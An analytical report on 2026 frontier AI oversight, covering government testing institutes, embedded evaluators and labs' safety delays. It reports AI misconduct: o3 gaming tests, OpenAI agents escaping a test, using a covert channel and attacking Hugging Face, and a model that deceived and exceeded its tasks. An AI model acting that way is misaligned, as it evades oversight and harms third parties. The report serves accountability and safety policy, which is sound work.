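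The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The criteria for trusted partners are not public. The federation wants federally funded research centres to check the NSA's work, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. This would take more time and staff, but the lack of an outside check is a bigger problem while the tests are secret.

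The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and presented it to technology companies on 4 August. A White House official gave CBS News no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. Cheaper models may well be less capable, but nobody can recall an open model if it later turns out to have a dangerous ability.

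CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Also in September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how anyone would check on them.

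The White House has meanwhile planned to bring in three of the testing centre's senior officials to report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics or deference to the industry could now influence the findings, while others hope that being close to the president will bring the centre money and attention. The critics' worry is much harder to dismiss because the secrecy leaves outsiders with no findings to compare with what the companies release.

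### A foothold, or a different programme

Reformists can fairly call the American agreements a foothold. They survived under a new administration that disliked the institute's original purpose, and their number grew from two to five. When Mythos Preview alarmed officials, the government already had staff who had tested frontier models and contracts it could extend. METR had hoped in 2023 that voluntary practice would prepare people and methods for later regulation, and to some extent it did.

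It is less clear how much the foothold mattered. Security agencies would probably have wanted to examine a model like Mythos even if no testing institute had existed, and when the White House designed its own process, it gave the main decision to the NSA. Burns's case also exposed a weakness in the reformist plan, since he had the kind of experience METR wanted regulators to hire and was dismissed because of his connection with a lab.

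The centre's formal mission did turn from safety towards national security, as the rival description says, but that description can make the change sound larger than it was. Biological, chemical and cyber misuse were central to the labs' own safety frameworks from the beginning, and testing for them is useful safety work under either name. The real losses are that the centre gives less attention to AI that escapes human control and has stopped publishing. Britain's institute still does both, so working with governments did not make either loss unavoidable.

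British access is also fragile because Britain has no means of insisting on it. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. OpenAI submitted its new Astra model to the institute for testing that same week. Anthropic may have been responding to American restrictions, since it was coordinating with the US government on who abroad could use the model. The institute did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn.

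Governments can still stop a model by other means. That summer the Trump administration temporarily banned exports of the earlier Mythos generation after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. It isn't clear whether CAISI's tests contributed to the decision. If they did, the findings had more influence than the agreements' text suggests, although an export ban protects only people abroad.

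For the absorption prediction, the agreements are weak evidence. A lab that signs one gives up some staff time and a little secrecy, and gains a reputation for cooperation. It keeps control of the release. Both the strong and the weak form predict that labs will keep a promise on those terms, and most of them have. A better test would be a case in which an institute found a serious problem shortly before a launch and the lab waited at real cost. The fixes that Anthropic made are welcome, but they are too cheap to settle anything. (Private evaluators and laws that require testing raise the same question under different terms.)

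These institutes also matter to abolitionists, because the conditional treaty proposed in TIME would have government institutes judge when states must halt unsafe training. To do that, an institute would need to be able to require labs to hand over a model, recognise when the model was behaving well only for the test, and get its warning to people who could stop the work. At the end of 2026, both institutes still depended on the labs to hand over models voluntarily.

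## What independent evaluators have been allowed to see and say

Private groups were testing frontier models before the government institutes existed. ARC Evals, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The group announced that September that it would become independent, and took the name METR in December, according to its *Updates*. METR later said that all its early work with the labs was under confidentiality agreements, and that it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

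Apollo Research, founded in 2023, looks for scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. It built a demonstration for the Bletchley summit in which a language model deceived its users under pressure (Apollo Research, 2024). It was still testing OpenAI's models in July 2026, when it assessed GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage.

### Tests before release

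In April 2025 METR reported that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, less than it had for the earlier o1. It expected that more testing effort would have drawn better performance from the models. It also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidate for launch. That does not establish how many days they had for testing.

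The time matters because a short test can show that a model has a dangerous skill but is poor evidence that it lacks one. OpenAI released both models anyway, and METR could only publish its doubts, so the outside evaluation seems to have changed nothing. The release may still have been reasonable, since cheating on tests is far from catastrophic.

A review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to let anyone download, had more effect. Because someone might retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI tried this itself to see how dangerous the result would be, and asked outsiders, including METR, to criticise its method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that their feedback changed the final procedure, and that the company published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. The reviewers improved the evidence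 behind the release, but nothing suggests that they came close to stopping it.

The same post included extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed the company's written approval before publishing, and the output of unreleased models was confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results. The right to approve publications is the more worrying term, because when an evaluator publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether they found nothing or were not allowed to publish.

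### From testing models to examining companies

METR had meanwhile begun to review the labs' own arguments about risk. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

A later review led Anthropic to plan changes to a public report. The company's February 2026 Risk Report assessed the danger of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automated AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for Anthropic's planned changes, and expected the company to revise the public report to match. This was a modest success, because the flaw was in the report's argument and Anthropic could fix it without holding back a model.

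Evaluators also wanted to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model isn't enough. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't learn about from the model alone. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In that summer's best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

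Short visits had already uncovered new vulnerabilities at two labs. In March 2026 METR published the findings of a staff member who had spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it published the findings of a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group.

METR also ran a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR sent them the draft report to notify them, without seeking their approval. Any company could withdraw at any time.

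### The terms of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator works for an outside body, and a lab gives them employee-like access to assess its risks. After the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would host such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would too.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. The table compares the three arrangements whose public terms are most detailed.

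| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
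| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely only with people OpenAI has approved | No terms announced |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

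All three groups may tell readers when redactions have affected their work. This is a real improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which let the company refuse approval outright. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors,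 and that they can ask to speak to other staff (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He also noted that the company tied the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI had scaled back a promise made during a scandal within about nine weeks of making it, as we would expect from the weak form of the absorption prediction. It may expand the commitment again, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

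Under one of the other two OpenAI agreements, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Under the other, Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

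Payment from the labs is less of a problem than one might expect. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve its staff. METR is funded by donations. It used Anthropic's models for free in its autumn assessment there but took no fee.

The labs' control over access is a bigger problem. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire, and until then OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any additional access. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Anthropic promised METR ongoing access, but Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the company can revoke whatever authority METR has.

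### What METR found at Anthropic

The first large product of this access, METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, appeared on 5 November. Over eleven weeks from August to October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held roughly fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)).

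METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the multiple was 1.9, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

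Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. That may be because METR had started work in August, before the announcement. The next assessment will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

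METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A doubling plausibly due to AI would cross the RSP's threshold for AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

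METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have discovered from the public report how close the private estimate was to that threshold.

In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. It accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off it was still assessing. It also said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which is a different position from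 "not yet by a factor of 2", though some of the difference may reflect a real change, since METR was measuring progress up to October.

### Dependence and borrowed credibility

Abolitionists object that a lab which chooses its examiners gains a reputation for openness while keeping control, and that the examiners come to depend on its goodwill. Gyges makes a version of this argument that doesn't rely on wanting a halt. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Amodei's comparison with banking made the arrangement sound like oversight when it wasn't, since a bank can't send its examiners home.

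METR describes its purpose more modestly. In a 2026 online discussion, one of its senior staff said it aims to keep the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. METR would keep asking how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and would "aim to explain not persuade". The staff member added that if political will grew, good information could help governments use it well. METR has also worried about giving labs undeserved credibility. It published an earlier statement partly to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the labs and would raise the alarm if it saw something serious.

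Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, she says, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public.

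The redactions weaken this defence the most. If an evaluator can publish its conclusions but not its evidence, readers have to trust it instead of judging for themselves, which makes it a certifier again whether it wants to be one or not. News reports encourage readers to see it that way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group", a description that Gyges would dispute.

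METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured organisation, however. It criticised Anthropic's February report, suggested that the company might have crossed its own threshold, and put the redactions at the top of its assessment. It is less clear how unwelcome these findings were to Anthropic. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down since September, and Anthropic's letter to the Commons committee said the same acceleration had prompted that campaign. A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a much better test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's willingness to tolerate it.

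### An industry standards body

One way to make evaluators less dependent on a single lab is to put an institution between them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. CNN reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks began before that month's alarm about AI safety, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Elon Musk separately suggested that rival companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models.

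A shared body could apply the same tests to every company, and an evaluator that displeased one company wouldn't automatically lose its work. But the companies could still act together to deny the body money or access. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires most of them to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They also need agreed measurements, a way to report failures to the people affected, and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find. Without that rule, a lab could still release a model that failed a test.

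## What the labs did when safety was costly

For now, a lab that learns something alarming about its own model decides for itself whether to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that choice several times in 2026, when waiting could have lost them revenue and their place in the race. Their choices test the absorption prediction more directly than their written policies do, because publishing a policy requires almost no sacrifice.

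### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US military wanted Anthropic to loosen the terms on which it could use the company's models. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, although it risked losing a government customer. It kept its terms even after the government designated it a supply-chain risk, which meant it could also lose business from firms that sell to the military.

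It's hard to believe that Anthropic's leaders defied their own government for publicity, though the refusal may have appealed to employees and many customers, and the damage to the company's expected value was small and brief. Relations with the government later partly recovered. By May Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with the Commerce Department, and by September it was coordinating with the government on who abroad could use its newest model.

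This decision fits the test for refuting the strong form of the prediction better than any other in this section. Anthropic's leaders must have expected it to hurt the company badly, and they didn't back down when it began to. The example's weakness is that limiting what customers may do with a model doesn't slow the building of stronger ones, which is what abolitionists mostly care about.

### The restricted release of Mythos

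Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It gave up whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it lost by restricting access to Mythos. Having a model too dangerous to sell also made the company look capable, and if it lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to all its customers, it lost less than it seemed to. Still, Anthropic didn't drop the restriction after a few weeks, as it might have if it had only wanted publicity for the launch. Five months later, it released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group as well.

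Restricting a release also leaves the company's own researchers free to use the model, including to develop its successor. A lab can therefore hold a model back from the public without falling behind technically. Decisions about training are better evidence of whether labs will slow the race than decisions about release.

### How OpenAI pressed ahead

The best-documented case of a lab pressing ahead despite safety warnings comes from OpenAI. Some months before July 2026, two employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company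 added no security measures.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited. Many people called the incident a "warning shot", and METR and Redwood Research investigated it. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) said that around 700 agents took part in the attack, trying to get the answers to the task OpenAI was evaluating them on.

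OpenAI had also missed signs of trouble in its own systems. In late May an internal team noticed agents communicating through an improvised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises these details from OpenAI's technical report. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

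Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more innocent explanation than commercial haste. He said the company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had underestimated this system and hadn't applied them to the test, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 for a Chinese financial news site. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster.

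Even if Pachocki's explanation is true, OpenAI may still have a problem. The employees had complained about monitoring in particular, and the reported reply was about the schedule, not the models' capabilities. Large companies receive many internal warnings, and reporters tend to hear about the ones that came true, so two emails don't prove that OpenAI ignored every such concern. But the monitoring tools existed, and using them more widely would probably have been a much smaller burden than the delays that followed. The executives still put the release date first, which fits the absorption prediction well.

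### The partial halt in August

OpenAI slowed down after the incident. In early August it paused some testing of Astra, its next model, and on 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training. Sam Altman said, in remarks reported by 杨, that Astra's training had by then been on hold for more than two weeks and that the company's largest run was waiting for new safety rules. OpenAI moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring. It did not estimate how long the delay would last.

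OpenAI said it paused some training because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks from its models. Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Researchers had seen several signs of misalignment while capabilities grew faster than they expected, and Altman said no single event had prompted the pause.

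There were other pressures besides the share offering earlier critics had pointed to. A week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026). State attorneys general were also taking an interest, and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena the following week.

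OpenAI's written policy also gave it a reason to pause. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company had found that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. If Astra had reached that level, continuing development before the safeguards were in place would have broken OpenAI's own rule. Reformists can reasonably count this as an if-then commitment that applied when it was needed, although the accident had by then given OpenAI strong reasons to stop even without a written policy. The company planned to revise the framework, and Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond it.

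On 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the halt, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He was writing about the training of future models, and a company can sell a finished model while it holds back the next, so the release and his statement aren't strictly inconsistent. But the early release makes the halt look like a smaller sacrifice. However much it set back OpenAI's research, it kept the new flagship from customers for weeks rather than months.

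### Amodei's first essay on pacing

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), the leader of OpenAI's main rival, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown a large group of agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. He argued that a group with similar aims but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

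He said pacing meant that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He specified that it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei also said the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense to him because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believed that if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the "surgical" pause that Alexander described in 2023.

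The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab hosts embedded evaluators.
2. Labs in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The only step Anthropic committed to take unilaterally was the first, hosting evaluators. That may make a slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't slow anything by itself. As of 12 September, Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down but had not yet promised to do so on its own.

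### Nine hours of endorsements

AI industry leaders rarely agree, but three of them responded favourably to Amodei's essay the day it came out (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed work. Berkowitz's account includes nobody from Meta.

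In an interview on the Friday, which Fortune released the next day, Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The endorsements contained no specific commitments. Berkowitz noted that the labs had yet to agree on what oversight and "slow" meant.

He also suggested a motive. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, many legislators wanted to act against AI, and Sanders was pushing to force a pause. By slowing down voluntarily, the companies might avoid a crackdown on terms they hadn't chosen. That is plausible, but there was also political pressure against a pause. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the whole thing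 was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour, or an election stunt.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made a different complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. His point about Anthropic's position is strong, because a limit that applies to everybody tends to preserve the current order, which benefits the leader most. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives would be weaker if it slowed down first and alone.

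### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

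In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 even though METR found that it tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. In September 2026 the company held back a model for similar faults. The change may reflect higher standards, worse faults or both.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI could hardly have released the model. The New York Times published its report on the ignored warnings the day after Reuters reported the decision, and states were still investigating the July attack. Another incident, with a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests, would have been ruinous. A model that deceives people and goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, and customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an improved version.

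The decision still shows that a failed alignment test can stop a release at a frontier lab, which is one of the things reformists hoped tests would do. But it is weak evidence about what the company would do if the stakes were higher, because the company lost little by abandoning an incremental model for a better one a few weeks later.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in a second essay that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining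 Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company calls this wait experimental and regards it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

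Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented these steps as part of a longer record, writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also restated his disagreement with abolitionists. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

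#### The criticism

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but the company published no criteria for ending the delay. Chris Painter regretted the same loss of fixed thresholds in the company's rewritten policy. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic might eventually be able to say whether the extra weeks achieved their purpose.

Anthropic can also recover part of the lost time through other work. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its time and computing power on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, Anthropic would be calling an ordinary gap between runs a pause. Another reader answered that Amodei had stated the delay so publicly that someone inside the company would expose it if it were fake.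 That is some protection, but a whistleblower would have little to expose if the gap were partly natural and partly deliberate.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the one Amodei proposes to require by law. Anthropic has a fair excuse, since waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage, while a law would make its competitors wait too. But every other lab could use the same excuse, and the same reasoning led Anthropic in February to withdraw its pledge to pause.

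Some people doubted the motive. One reader noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. Employees had also been pressing for restraint, in an open letter on pacing and in conversations with reporters. Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

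The argument that a lab slows down to please investors is weaker here than it was in August. Anthropic had already sold its shares, so the announcement can't have helped it sell them. The shares did rise 15.9% on the day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently weren't alarmed by the delay, though one day's price movement is weak evidence of what the company's leaders expected when they chose to delay.

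Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory gives Anthropic a further reason for restraint. He says that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If that works as he describes, a safety measure takes time but also attracts talented people. Reformists would see this as the strategy succeeding, but it means that nobody can count the whole six weeks as a sacrifice.

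### Whether the delays are large

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The table compares the six-week delay with those leads and with the extra time for alignment research that he hoped to gain when he wrote his first essay. In the table, "a few months" means three.

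| Yardstick | Six weeks as a share of it |
|---|---|
| A three-month lead over another American lab | 46% |
| A six-month lead over Chinese labs | 23% |
| A one-year lead over Chinese labs, or one extra year for alignment research | 12% |
| Two extra years for alignment research | 6% |

Six weeks is therefore a lot of time to give a close competitor, but little compared with the time Amodei thinks researchers need. Anthropic would lose the full six weeks only if the competitor kept going at full speed. Another of StanislavKrym's readers, who considered the measures costly, said that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost very little ground to it.

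The delay looks even smaller compared with the recent acceleration. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which would mean the company makes two years of progress at the old pace every calendar year. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, that would fall to about 1.8 years (2 × 46/52). To return to the old pace, Anthropic would have to stop for 26 weeks a year, or for 12 weeks using METR's low estimate of a 1.3-fold speedup and about 35 using its high estimate of a threefold one. Delaying one stage of training doesn't stop all progress, so the real effect is probably smaller.

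The 14-day wait delays research even less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model let them work 20% faster (an invented figure), they would do 14 days' work during the wait instead of 16.8, and would need a little over two days at the new speed to make up the difference. If the new model doubled their speed, they would need seven days.

The wait also gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong with a model before it helps build its successor. Two weeks may be too short for that. An internal team at OpenAI saw the first signs in late May, but the company didn't grasp how serious they were until July.

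Amodei wrote in his first essay that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6–12 months, so slowing down by even one year would use up all of it. A second year would require an agreement with China. Abolitionists have been asking for such an agreement, but they want it to stop frontier development, while Amodei wants development to continue more slowly.

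### The strong form and the weak form after 2026

Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with the absolute version of the strong prediction, that no costly reform survives. A defender can still make the narrower claim that labs never accept a real cost by delaying more capable models. Anthropic's training delay is the best test of this so far, because the company says that nothing had gone wrong and that it chose to wait. It had also waited until the end of August to disclose its April training freeze, which suggests that the freeze was not for publicity.

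These cases seriously weaken the narrower claim but don't quite refute it. In early December the delay still had weeks to run, so most of the sacrifice was yet to come. If the safety work is unfinished in January and Anthropic extends the delay even though a competitor is about to release something better, that would be very strong evidence against the claim. If Anthropic starts on time, the strength of the evidence will depend largely on whether anyone outside the company can confirm that it met the higher standard. Sceptics who think six weeks is too short to count should say now how long would be enough.

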